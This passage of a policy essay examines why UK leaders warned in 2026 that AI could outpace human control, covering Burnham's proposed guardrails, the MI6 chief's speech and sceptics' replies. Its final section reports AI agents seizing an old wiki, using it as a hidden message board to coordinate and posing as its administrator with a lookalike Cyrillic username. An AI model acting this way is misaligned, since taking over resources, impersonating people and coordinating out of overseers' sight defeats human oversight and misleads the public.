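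The prime minister's warning best explains her wording and timing. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had briefed him on the growing risks. AISI also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

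Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Metreweli's requests in Doha closely match this list. She also said that regulation would fall behind, and that this was understood by the prime minister and King Charles, who had gathered AI executives that week to launch principles for "responsible development". Burnham had said that humans "must always retain control", and Metreweli said that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control".

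The most likely account combines these explanations. The events of 2026 alarmed AISI and then the prime minister, whose government had been preparing an international effort since at least September, when he spoke at the United Nations. Metreweli presented that policy to diplomats in Doha, adding what MI6 knew about weapons and hostile states. MI6 may have reached the same view independently, or even helped Burnham reach his. Her speech is not enough to tell, because a chief who merely agreed with the prime minister would have said much the same.

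### Sceptics

In September, before she gave her warning, two critics had questioned the ideas behind it. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, was sceptical of recursive self-improvement. Many AI researchers and entrepreneurs expect a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself so quickly that its abilities rise suddenly. Naam's question is fair, because METR's later estimate of a doubled pace is a large change but far short of an explosion. GovAI, which takes the possibility seriously, acknowledges that extra research effort may bring diminishing returns and that some tasks are hard to automate, but it thinks the feedback loop could overcome both.

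Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, argued that calling agents "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as human and obscures more important issues. This is a weak objection to Metreweli, who warned that capabilities might outgrow oversight and did not say that AI would rebel.

Moody did not dismiss the danger, and one of his examples supports her demand for openness. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. They posed as its administrator with a username that replaced a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. According to Moody, OpenAI knew about this for many months before telling anyone. Under Burnham's guardrails, companies would report such incidents quickly, but AISI wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for frontier AI developers.
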